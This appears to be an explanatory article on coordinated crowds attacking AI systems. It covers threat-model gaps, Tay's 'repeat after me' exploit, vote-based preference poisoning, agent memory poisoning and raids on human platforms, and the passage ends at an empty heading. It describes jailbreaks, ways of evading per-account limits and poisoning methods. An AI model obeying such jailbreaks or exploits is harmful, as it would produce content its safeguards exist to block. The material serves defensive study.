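# Organized adversarial crowds in AI threat models

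## Threat models and the assumption of independent users

An organized adversarial crowd is a set of people or accounts that attack the same system while sharing methods, splitting the work or building on each other's attempts, with or without a leader. Social platforms have dealt with such crowds for years, and AI systems that anyone can use now attract them too. Defenders plan for attacks by writing a threat model, which is a description of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what the defender can see. A threat model for a deployed AI system usually describes one bad user at a time.

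### The parts of a threat model

A company might train a large language model to answer questions but refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. It then offers the model as a public chatbot through a website and an API, which lets other software send requests. A threat model for this chatbot starts with the attacker's goal, which might be to get the weapon instructions, embarrass the company or copy the model. Capability covers what the attacker can do, from typing messages by hand to running a script that sends thousands. Knowledge ranges from what any visitor can learn to the model's internal parameters. Access covers the points where the attacker can interact with the system: the chat window, the API settings, the web pages the chatbot reads, or the company's training data.

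The last part is what the defender can see. The company logs conversations, along with their times, network addresses and payment details, but it has no record of two users swapping prompts on a forum beforehand.

Authors include different things in a threat model. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, define it as the risks under evaluation together with the actions and information available to the adversary. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a catalog of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its flaws, lists what testers should define about the adversary: objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources and constraints. Both lists describe the attacker and leave out what the defender can observe.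 Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, write a separate model of the defender, with its own objective and powers. The defender model is probably the most important part for coordinated attacks, because a defender who examines users one at a time cannot observe coordination between them.

An attacker who wants forbidden instructions will often try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. A company can defend its chatbot against jailbreaks with a safety classifier, a second model that reads the user's message or the chatbot's reply and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Classifiers miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that are wrongly flagged. A rate of one in a thousand would produce ten thousand false alarms a day on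 ten million harmless daily conversations.

The company identifies users by their accounts, which link requests to something like an email address or a payment card. It can ban an account or set a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account, device or IP address may make in a given time. In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many accounts that pose as independent users, which gets around both measures as long as new accounts are easy to get.

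### Where the assumption sits

Few threat models explicitly state that users act independently. The assumption is implicit in the choice of unit that a safeguard scores, a limit caps or a test counts.

Safeguards mostly score one exchange at a time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks and defenses, describes a range of detection systems that classify a user's input, a model's output or both. Brown and colleagues observe that standard monitors treat conversations in isolation. If twenty people each try one variant of a jailbreak and nineteen fail, each of those nineteen accounts shows one refused request, as do the accounts of many curious people who never try again.

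As a remedy, Brown and colleagues propose a detector that keeps a buffer of a user's past requests and analyzes them together. This extends monitoring from the conversation to the account but no further, since the defender in their model tracks each user by a stable account or identifier. They acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts. Their detector is still a per-account monitor, meaning one that evaluates one conversation or one account at a time, though it is much better than a filter with no memory.

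Rate limits depend more visibly on the assumption that users are independent, because a cap on each account restrains a person only if they cannot get more accounts or enlist other people. Vassilev and colleagues list a cap on the total number of queries available to users among the measures that can make attacks harder, and they note that such restrictions may also have drawbacks for legitimate users. They warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers who try to copy a model by querying it can circumvent both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

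Tests also tend to assume that attackers work alone. Brown and colleagues limited each attack method to twelve calls to the guarded model per task. An equal limit is sensible for comparing methods, but the resulting success rates describe an attacker who stops at twelve calls. They reveal little about a group whose members each make twelve calls and share whatever came closest to working. Vassilev and colleagues argue more generally that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck." A crowd has more hours and accounts than one person, and more chances to get lucky.

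Assuming that users are independent is still defensible. Most users of a chatbot are strangers to each other. Judging an account on its own record takes few resources, doesn't require pooling private conversations, and lets the provider give a banned user a reason based on that user's own conduct. A detector that looks for similarity between accounts will also encounter benign coordination, which is similar behavior among ordinary users that can look like a campaign. For example, a class of students may paste in the same homework question on a Sunday evening.

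### How NIST and MITRE describe the attacker

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants to violate (availability, integrity, privacy, or the restrictions on misuse), what the attacker knows, and what the attacker controls (training data, the model itself, outside resources that the model reads, or queries). They do not classify attacks by the number of attackers or the relation between them. They define direct prompting attacks, which include jailbreaks, as arising "when the attacker is the primary user of the system," which assumes that the attacker and the user are one person.

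Groups do appear elsewhere in the taxonomy, mostly in its discussion of poisoning, the corruption of a model through the data it learns from. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users on Twitter, and several large-scale efforts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails.

The taxonomy goes further on federated learning, in which many devices, or clients, train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. An adversary may control some of these clients. Attacks that degrade the shared model's accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of them, and most defenses are designed to identify malicious updates when the server combines everyone's contributions. So one branch of the field already treats the share of hostile participants as important. The section on prompting attacks includes no similar measure, although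 it does recommend identity checks and vetting for users or organizations.

The taxonomy also notes that an attack on a language model can be universal, meaning it works for many different requests, or transferable, meaning it works on models other than the one it was found on. These properties make a prompt worth sharing. NIST's draft guidance on misuse of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) is chiefly for the companies that develop them, and it attributes misuse risk partly to the motivations, resources and constraints of malicious actors. An analyst using this guidance could treat a group as an actor with more resources, but that would account for the group's size and not for how its members learn from each other.

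The scale that Verma and colleagues use has a similar gap. Their adversaries range from a hobbyist or ordinary user to a state, and their five levels of access range from the chat window to the training process. Skill and resources typically rise with access. The chat window is the widest attack surface because anyone can use it. A thousand hobbyists who share what they find are hard to place on this scale. Each has the lowest level of access and perhaps no technical training, yet together they can search more widely than a small professional team.

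ATLAS comes from computer security, where analysts describe intrusions step by step. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics, techniques and mitigations, built because traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The July 2026 edition has sixteen tactics, and each description opens with "The adversary is." The singular is weak evidence that ATLAS assumes a lone attacker, since the entries for individual techniques generally refer to "adversaries." Better evidence is the content of techniques such as "Establish Accounts," which covers creating accounts to reach resources or impersonate a victim but does not mention spreading one campaign over many accounts. Other techniques have adversaries search published research for known weaknesses and reuse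 attack code that somebody else released, which describes sharing from the recipient's side.

The case studies in ATLAS include crowds. MITRE gives each case an actor field, which may hold a person, a research team or "Unknown." *Tay Poisoning*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the Tay record, lists the actor as "4chan Users," after the anonymous message board, and its summary describes a coordinated attack. An analyst can therefore record a crowd in ATLAS once somebody has established that there was one. The actor field is just a label, however, and does not show whether those users had a plan, a leader or only a link to the same thread.

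### Crowds, organizations and single operators

That missing detail matters because different attackers can leave the same log. Imagine five hundred accounts send a chatbot nearly the same jailbreak over one weekend. Somebody may have posted the prompt on a forum, and five hundred readers tried it with no leader and no further contact between them. An organization may have split the work, with some members writing prompts, others buying accounts and others selling the output. Or one operator may be running all five hundred accounts from a script.

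The company's best response depends on whether it faces forum readers, an organization or a single operator. Banning the forum readers removes them one by one while the prompt stays in circulation, so fixing the weakness that the prompt exploits will do more. An organization may depend on a few suppliers or specialists, and cutting off its source of accounts could stop members whom the company never identifies. Account linking, which uses payment, network, device or behavior data to infer that accounts belong to one operation, works best against a single operator. It should find very little among the forum readers, because they are separate people.

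An incident in ATLAS gives some idea of how investigators tell independent activity from activity with a common origin. According to MITRE, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many samples that had arrived on a virus-sharing platform within a short time. All the samples had the same compile time, and the researchers concluded that someone had used a tool to turn one original file into many variants. Without comparing the samples, they could have mistaken the rise for a wave of separate victims or contributors. The comparison did not establish who was responsible, and ATLAS lists the actor as "Unknown."

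Counting accounts can also underestimate the number of users, because many people can share one account. In a case that MITRE lists as "LLM Jacking," intruders used stolen credentials to reach language models on cloud services. They set up a proxy, a server that passes on other people's requests, to give cybercriminals access to the models. The model's provider would see a legitimate customer's account, with an unknown number of strangers using it.

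Crowds gain their advantage over separate attackers through three behaviors. The simplest is sharing prompts. One person finds a jailbreak and others copy it, which takes no skill and saves them the search. Verma and colleagues point to public websites and a Reddit forum that hold large collections of such prompts. Crowds also divide labor, so that someone who is good at writing prompts need not also know how to obtain accounts or judge the answers. Finally, participants iterate together, altering each other's attempts and learning from the failures as well as the successes. Sharing and iterating can be hard to tell apart. Verma and colleagues trace several sophisticated automated attacks back to simpler manual ones, including a prompt that an enthusiast first posted on Reddit and that researchers later developed into software.

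These behaviors leave defenders different evidence. Copied prompts produce near-identical text in many accounts, which is easy to match once somebody compares the accounts. Iteration produces variants that change over days and pass from one account to another, so exact text matching will miss many of them. Divided labor may leave the least evidence, because the pieces need not resemble each other and some of the work, such as buying accounts or assembling the answers, happens outside the conversations that the company records.

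## Tay, 2016: a crowd attacks a chatbot that learns from its users

The 4chan users who attacked Tay mostly shared prompts. One person found a weakness, somebody posted it on a message board within minutes, and strangers copied it. There is much less evidence that Tay learned bigotry from its users, although later writers have usually told the story that way.

### From launch to withdrawal

Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Tay wrote in the style of a teenage American girl and was meant to entertain people aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes both as systems that store past conversations, search them for a situation like the current one and rank the possible replies. Microsoft expected Tay to improve as more people talked to it.

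Users of /pol/, the politics board on 4chan, noticed Tay the same day. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, pieced together a timeline on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay opened at 11:00. For almost six hours, users from the board baited the chatbot more or less at random, which got them some laughs but, in Thomas's view, did no lasting damage. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would repeat any text that followed the phrase "repeat after me." Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and an example on /pol/.

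Asking Tay to "repeat after me" got past its other defenses. In one exchange in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, a user tries to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, and switches to "repeat after me" when Tay declines to comment on such issues. That user had joined in after seeing that Tay would say almost anything. Word also spread on 8chan, a similar board.

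By that night Tay had praised Hitler, called for genocide and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets and may also have written some replies by hand. According to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), some users kept trying to get Tay to endorse Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games, and Tay then began sending nearly identical replies condemning it. Microsoft took Tay offline shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after launch. Counts of its tweets range from more than 93,000 to more than 96,000.

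Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologized that Friday in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had installed filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay "under a variety of conditions." He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack." He did not name the vulnerability or estimate how many people took part. Lee said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that nobody had tested what a hostile crowd would do.

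### Repetition, learning and organization

There is good evidence that Tay repeated offensive text on users' command. *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (The Verge, 2016) reports, from a search of Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest simply copied what users had typed. In the blog post *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016), Davi Ottenheimer claims to have analyzed tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had dictated almost every objectionable one. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so readers cannot check the proportion. The post also explains that the tweets looked spontaneous because attackers took screenshots of the final line and left out the command above it.

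The evidence that Tay learned offensive text from its users consists of a handful of tweets. The most cited is its reply to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Tay also both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, the transgender former athlete, in replies that nobody had dictated. These tweets show that Tay could produce offensive text by itself, but not where that text came from. Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before launch, and Thomas read the Gervais tweet as a typical mistake of a program that links related words from a large collection of text.

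Better evidence would be a phrase that users fed to Tay and that Tay later repeated, unprompted, to someone else. Thomas at first wrote that this had happened, but withdrew the claim in an update to the post after looking for examples and finding none.

The withdrawn claim still appears in other accounts. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says Tay internalized the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, and gives the Gervais tweet as an example. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a forerunner of ATLAS, records the incident as poisoning of Tay's training data. Microsoft helped build that matrix, so its staff may have known more than they published, but the entry cites only Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article. PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record says attackers used the "repeat after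 me" function to skew the dataset. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) still uses Tay as its example of deliberate poisoning.

It is unclear where Tay's "repeat after me" function came from. Thomas argued in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016) that it was a leftover rule from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot. The match is loose, since the public version of ALICE that Thomas tried repeated text after "repeat this" but not after "repeat after me." A later IT Pro article, *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, still described it as unclear whether Microsoft had built the function in or Tay had learned it. Without Microsoft's logs and code, the safest reading is that users dictated much of the worst output, and that learning from the attackers may also have contributed, though nobody has measured how much.

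"Coordinated" also needs qualification. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, a 4chan post linked to Tay's account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. This fits the usual description of a raid, a burst of hostile activity against one target that is called for in one place online and carried out in another. But the threads Thomas read show enthusiasm and no plan, and many participants may have joined because they saw the results on Twitter. The crowd shared a target and, from 16:55, a method, but none of these accounts identifies a leader or a division of labor.

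### How learning changes what a group can do

A successful attack on a chatbot that doesn't learn changes only the reply to the person who typed it. Other people encounter the result only if they copy the prompt or see a screenshot. Telling Tay to repeat a message worked the same way, except that other people could see the reply on Twitter.

A chatbot that learns from its users gives attackers a second way to influence what it says. The company pools users' messages or ratings, updates the model from that pool, and gives everyone the updated model. The attackers' messages today can therefore affect what the chatbot tells other users next month. Banning the attackers does not undo the change unless the company also removes their data and retrains the model.

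One person can sometimes corrupt a chatbot that learns from its users. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist within a day or two of going live, and who traced the change to a single vitriolic user. But on a popular service, each user contributes only a tiny part of the data the chatbot learns from, and the company can limit how much each account adds.

A group can get past a cap on ratings per account. Suppose a company collects a million ratings a month, fifty of them about a local politician, and accepts at most five ratings per account on any topic. One hostile user can supply five of the 55 ratings about the politician. Forty hostile users can supply 200 of 250, or 80 percent, without any account breaking a rule, and still account for only 0.02 percent of the month's ratings. If the company treats accounts as independent, it will also count forty people who agreed on an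 answer beforehand as forty separate pieces of evidence for that answer.

### Finding the trolls among the users

A company that wants to keep learning from its users has to decide whose feedback to trust. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a small language model to classify sentences as safe or unsafe, using labels from simulated users. Half of the users were helpers, who labeled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The sentences came from crowdworkers, but the researchers generated the false labels. Each training set had only 200 sentences, about ten per user, so a typical experiment had about twenty users.

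They compared two main ways of discounting bad feedback. Filtering by example trains the model on part of the data, uses it to predict labels for the rest, and discards any sentence whose predicted label differs from the user's. Filtering by user makes the same comparison across everything a user has submitted, and drops users whose labels differ from the predictions too often. The best method overall combined the two, dropping the worst users and then removing suspicious examples from those who remained. The table gives the final model's error rates on clean test data.

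| Type of troll | Behavior | No filter | By example | By user and example | Perfect filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Flips the label 80% of the time on ordinary sentences | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Does the same on sentences written to be hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe | Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
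| Lazy | Labels at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight | Submits only hard, unsafe sentences and marks them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

A user's record helps because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. Dropping whole users without the second step worked less well because part-time trolls also supply good labels. Its error rate against standard trolls was 23 percent. When there were no trolls, the combined filter slightly raised the error rate, from 4 to 5 percent.

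Gaslight trolls defeated every method, and most of the filters did worse than no filter at all. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the trouble is that none of the hard, unsafe sentences are correctly labeled. A model that has seen such sentences labeled only as "safe" will probably give them the same label as the trolls do, so comparing the model's labels with a user's no longer exposes the trolls.

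The researchers also tested their approach on conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31 percent of the human messages to be poor quality, and 42 percent of those to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, a softer method that judged each message alongside the user's other messages detected low-quality input better than one that judged each message alone.

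Ju and colleagues did not test colluding trolls. Their simulated trolls follow the same policy but do not choose a common target, share information or adapt to the filter. The gaslight trolls come closest to colluding, because they all push the model in one direction on one kind of input, and the filters could not handle them. Filtering by user also depends on each troll having a bad record, so a group that spread its false labels thinly over many accounts would weaken that signal. However, a simulation in which half the users are hostile is in one respect harsher than what most real services would face.

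### Poisoning through votes and memory

Tay is now mainly of historical interest, since its defenses were crude and a simple command defeated them. But users' input can still change the model everyone uses. Companies that run large language models collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and periodically use them for preference tuning, which makes replies like the approved ones more likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attacker could do with only prompts and votes. The attacker prompts the model to give either an ordinary answer or a false one, more or less at random, and upvotes the false one when it appears.

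In one experiment, the researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples about an invented animal with 1,800 ordinary ones. After tuning, the model picked the false statement in up to 65 percent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5 percent before, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 73 percent of the time after tuning on 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, though it already did so 34 percent of the time before tuning. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned votes all pushing the same way, while ordinary feedback concerns other things and does not cancel them.

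Hillel and colleagues present this as an attack by a single user. But their training data contains only prompts, responses and votes, not who cast the votes, so twenty people casting ten poisoned votes each would get the same result while staying under a per-account cap. On these figures, a group that size could shift a small model's multiple-choice answers on a narrow subject.

Getting the model to produce falsehoods in answer to open questions was much harder. Tuning on up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40 percent of them poisoned, did not change its answers about the invented animal or the financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16 percent of answers. Insecure code was easier to induce, and 200 poisoned examples made the model write the flawed pattern in 60 percent of its solutions. The researchers think it is easier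 to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. A second tuning method had much weaker effects, with 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones. The main results also come from an open model with seven billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots, and commercial providers may filter feedback in ways the experiments did not.

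Researchers have begun looking for guarantees against this kind of attack. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) takes a method for certifying robustness against adaptive poisoning and applies it to a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how good a response is. The reward model was very simple, a linear function of features from an older language model.

AI agents can also take in poisoned content without being retrained. In *The Like Trap* (2026), simulated agents read a recommended feed and "liked" some of the posts. When they liked early poisoned posts, the recommender showed them posts from later stages of the attack, until those from the fifth and last stage filled half of what an agent saw. This took 179 to 248 of the 400 rounds, depending on the model. A small group could write the attack's 200 poisoned posts in an afternoon. However, each agent's likes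 shaped its own feed and did not alter a model that others use.

A crowd could also attack an agent through its memory. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attacks that get an agent to store instructions or preferences which then persistently change its behavior. The definition does not distinguish one user's private memory from a memory that many people share. Poisoning a private memory harms one user, but a single instruction stored in a shared memory might reach everyone who uses the agent, and the attackers would not need to outnumber the other users. A group would still have more chances than a lone attacker to get that instruction accepted.

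## Raids on YouTube, Zoom and Twitch

Most of what is known about the attack on Tay comes from screenshots, a blogger's timeline and a company apology. Researchers have studied raids on people much more closely. They have matched 4chan threads with YouTube comments, read posts in which students asked strangers to disrupt their Zoom classes, and logged chat from thousands of channels on Twitch, a livestreaming site.

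These raids targeted people, however, which limits what an AI company can learn from the results. Thirty hateful messages arriving within seconds can ruin a stream while the attackers watch. Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot needs only one good answer, doesn't need an audience and can wait. Findings about raids therefore apply to AI systems only where there is a separate reason to expect them to hold.

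### Matching a thread with the comments on a video

For *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) collected more than 8 million posts from /pol/ in the summer of 2016. To look for raids, they analyzed 19,568 YouTube videos that users had linked to in 10,809 threads. They compared the timing of posts in a thread with the timing of comments on the linked video, because activity in the two places should rise and fall together if people go back and forth, posting in both. Searching the threads for calls to attack would have missed many raids, since 4chan can ban users for explicit calls and a typical call is just a link with the words "you know what to do."

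The method first puts the thread and the video on the same timescale. Time 0 is when the link appears in the thread and time 1 is the thread's last post, so a thread that lasted twenty minutes can be compared with one that lasted a day. The researchers then subtract the time of every post from the time of every comment. If comments follow posts at a steady delay, many differences will fall close to that delay and the rest will scatter. A smoothed curve of the differences peaks at the most common value, which the researchers take as the lag between thread and video. Engineers call this technique cross-correlation.

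Suppose somebody posts a link to a video in a thread at minute 0, and four more posts follow at minutes 10, 30, 70 and 100. Three comments appear under the video at minutes 12, 31 and 73. The table gives the twelve differences in minutes between each comment and each of the four follow-up posts.

| Comment | Minus post at 10 | Minus post at 30 | Minus post at 70 | Minus post at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
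| Minute 12 | 2 | −18 | −58 | −88 |
| Minute 31 | 21 | 1 | −39 | −69 |
| Minute 73 | 63 | 43 | 3 | −27 |

Three of the differences are close together, at 1, 2 and 3 minutes, and the other nine are far apart. The lag is about 2 minutes, or 0.02 of the thread's lifetime. If the comments had come at minutes 310, 335 and 370, every difference would be between 210 and 360 minutes. The lag would then be between two and four thread lifetimes, with little reason to connect the comments to the thread. Real cases need many more comments, since three could line up by chance.

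A short lag does not prove a raid, because a news story can send people to a thread and a video at the same time. Hine and colleagues therefore compared the lag with two other signs. Using a crowdsourced dictionary of hate terms, they found that the lag shrank toward zero as the rate of hateful comments rose. They also found that videos sharing many commenters with at least one other video tended to be closely synchronized with their threads, as one would expect if the same raiders kept turning up. Commenting peaked during the thread's lifetime for 14 percent of the videos, but this is not a count of raids, and Hine and colleagues do not claim they can classify individual cases.

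An AI company could run the same test on its chatbot by comparing the timing of a forum thread that contains a jailbreak with the timing of incoming requests that resemble it. The two may match, because curious readers will probably try a prompt soon after they see it, before the company blocks it. But the company has to find the thread first, and many groups talk in private. Delay also matters much less to a jailbreaker than to a raider, who needs to arrive at the same time as the others.

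One raid in the study was aimed at AI systems. On September 22, 2016, after Google had announced machine-learning tools against trolling, a /pol/ user started a thread proposing "Operation Google," a plan to confuse such tools by replacing slurs with company names such as "Google" and "Skype." On /pol/, the word "google" rose that day to more than five times its normal rate, and the burst was over by September 26. On Twitter, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in only 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets on its busiest day. This suggests that the crowd was much better at changing its own vocabulary than at corrupting training data, although the count leaves out tweets that used the code words without a hashtag.

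### Predicting targets and recognizing attacks

In *You Know What to Do*, Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018) tried to predict at upload which YouTube videos raiders would attack. They treated 428 videos from Hine and colleagues' data as raided because they had a lag of less than a day and a high rate of hateful comments. They compared these with 789 videos linked on /pol/ without any sign of a raid and 14,444 other YouTube videos. Their classifiers used each video's title, tags and other metadata, its speech transcript, and its thumbnail. The most distinctive words in the transcripts included "police," "black" and "gun" for raided videos and "fun," "movie" and "love" for the others.

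The best version of the system would rank a random raided video as riskier than a random other video 94 percent of the time. This fell to 80 percent when both videos came from /pol/, where the subjects are more alike. Most of the system's predictive power came from the metadata.

In practice the system would be much less impressive than 94 percent sounds. One test contained 85 raided videos among nearly 15,000. The version that caught the most raids found 88 percent of them, but only 3 percent of the videos it flagged were raided, or about 75 of 2,400. Mariconti and colleagues estimate that 16 percent of videos would need some action, and point out that this is still less work than monitoring everything. They suggest that YouTube could warn the uploader, temporarily slow or suspend comments, or hold comments for approval, but they did not test these measures. All except the warning would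 restrict discussion of many videos that nobody was going to attack, probably most often those about race and policing.

A surge in comments is not enough to identify a raid, because surges are common. *TUBERAIDER* (Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues, 2023) examined 20,325 videos linked from /pol/, from a pro-Trump forum on Reddit, and from a group of Reddit forums for "incels," men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. All but 562 of the videos had at least one surge, and the videos with surges averaged 17.5 each. The system therefore also compares the words in the comments with each community's typical vocabulary. It chose the right community, or correctly chose none, for 75 percent of 200 videos.

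Saeed and colleagues labeled the videos by where users had linked to them, whether or not a raid followed, so that figure is not a success rate for detecting raids. Some of the videos were music that people liked, such as Earth, Wind & Fire's "Let's Groove," and their surges probably came from paid promotion or from the artists sharing the video on social media. When the researchers ran the system on 9,999 other videos, it traced 700 to the community that had linked them. Comments from the surges in those videos had an average toxicity score of 0.246 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.218 for surges that the system could not trace and 0.147 for ordinary videos. The differences are statistically significant, but the first is small. *The Chilling* (2025), a study of harassment of journalists on Twitter, uses a similarly cautious method, looking for coordination in the data without assuming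 that users are inclined to coordinate.

An AI company already knows that its own model is the target, so it would instead want to predict which safeguard a crowd will try next. A community's interests might help predict that, as they did for YouTube. A forecast with this many false alarms would be a poor reason to restrict anyone's account, but the company could reasonably use it to decide what its own testers examine first.

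### Zoom raids and the insiders who called for them

In *A First Look at Zoombombing*, Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020) studied how raiders got into private online meetings during the first seven months of 2020, when the pandemic moved classes and offices online. They collected posts with links to meetings on ten services and read 434 threads from 4chan and 3,510 English-language tweets. Of these, 123 threads and 95 tweets called on others to disrupt a meeting. Online classes were the target in 74 percent of those threads and 59 percent of those tweets.

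Most people who called for raids seem to have been legitimate participants in the meeting, typically students. The researchers attributed a post to an insider if it contained a phrase like "my teacher," gave a password, or told raiders which names to use to pass as members of the class. By these criteria, insiders wrote 70 percent of the threads and 82 percent of the tweets. The evidence is stronger for 4chan, where 58 of the 86 insider threads used the language of a participant. On Twitter, 64 of the 78 insider tweets included a password, which an outsider could have copied from a link the host had shared carelessly.

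These raids formed within minutes, but many calls for them failed. In 93 percent of the threads and 98 percent of the tweets, the meeting was already under way when the call went out. When anyone on 4chan replied, the first reply usually came within ten minutes, and the 37 threads with news from the meeting suggest that an attack was over within twenty minutes. Of the 100 threads that opened with a call, 46 got no reply. In 20 threads, users openly refused to take part, some because they were not the caller's "personal army."

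A public call on 4chan is thus more like a request to passersby than an order, and it is much more loosely organized than a state-run account network. More committed groups may have worked elsewhere. *Zooming Into Video Conferencing Privacy and Security Threats* (2020) cites a New York Times investigation that found thousands of people had gathered online to organize Zoom raids and share meeting passwords.

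Passwords do little to stop Zoom raids when a student is willing to post them. Zoom added its password option to curb these attacks, and online calls for raids that included passwords then became more common. A waiting room, where the host checks people before letting them in, works better but gives the host more to do, and raiders who use classmates' names are hard to spot. Ling and colleagues recommend giving each participant a personal link that only one person can use at a time. An insider who gave the link away would then have to stay out of the meeting, and the host could see whose link it was. At the time, only Zoom and Webex offered this, and Zoom required participants to log in. The researchers acknowledge that individual links make meetings less convenient and may not always be feasible. They based these judgments on what raiders and the people who called for raids wrote, since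 they could not observe the meetings.

The finding about insiders matters little for a public chatbot, where everyone who signs up has valid access. It matters more for restricted systems, such as a company's internal assistant or a model offered only to vetted customers. An authorized user can pass a login to strangers, just as a student can post a meeting password. Allowing each login only one session at a time would make sharing less useful, though the people sharing it could still take turns.

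### Bots and people on Twitch

In the summer of 2021, raiders flooded the chats of many Twitch streamers with racist and other hateful messages. For *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Han, Seering and colleagues logged almost 245 million chat messages from 9,664 channels over two weeks in September 2021. They started with messages from 1.3 million suspected bot accounts on a list compiled by Twitch users, searched for nearly identical messages from other accounts, and repeated the search until they found no more. They identified 60 raids on 57 channels, carried out by 1,583 accounts.

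Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 accounts, and the most any channel faced was 222. In most raids, all the messages arrived within 16 seconds. Nearly all the account names were random strings of letters and numbers, and almost two thirds of the accounts appeared in only one channel. One person with a script could have done this, which would make the raid a Sybil attack rather than the work of a crowd.

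Han and colleagues started their search from a list of bots, so it was likely to find bots and would have missed many raids that people carried out by hand. For privacy reasons, they also left out channels averaging fewer than 100 viewers. These make up the great majority of Twitch channels and include those of many streamers whom raiders attacked. The study shows what automated raids look like but doesn't estimate what share of raids were automated.

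Researchers interviewed seven Black or LGBTQ+ streamers. Raiders stayed in one streamer's chat for about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour stream, and other raiders published streamers' home addresses. A developer of moderation tools told the researchers that the raids began with a couple of people shouting slurs in a streamer's voice chat. The streamer reacted strongly and ended the stream, and the attackers came back to do it again. Later they automated their messages and organized on Discord, a chat service with private servers. Volunteers joined those servers under false names to report them, and the organizers responded by adding security measures.

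It is unclear how carefully the raiders chose their targets. Anti-Black racism appeared in 59 of the 60 raids, but only about a tenth of the raided streamers were Black. Twitch lets streamers label their channels with identity tags, which were much more common on raided channels. A Black or African American tag appeared on 9.6 percent of raided channels, compared with 0.2 percent of others, and an LGBTQIA+ tag on 13.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent. Han and colleagues suggest that attackers may have used the tags to find targets automatically and then sent them all the same text. The percentages for raided channels are based on 57 channels, so each represents fewer than ten streamers.

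Cai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in another paper titled *Hate Raids on Twitch*, analyzed 55 discussion threads and 3,944 comments from Reddit's main Twitch forum. Users described raids by bots, by people and by both together. In one case, an account posted graphic images on a streamer's Discord server, and they appeared on the live stream. A second account said it would have to report the streamer for broadcasting them. A third imitated the streamer's name, and a fourth posted insults. The viewer who described this thought it could have been a coordinated group or one person, and said it had looked like a series of odd coincidences at the time. A search for matching text, like the one Han and colleagues used, would not have connected these accounts.

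### What protection cost the streamers

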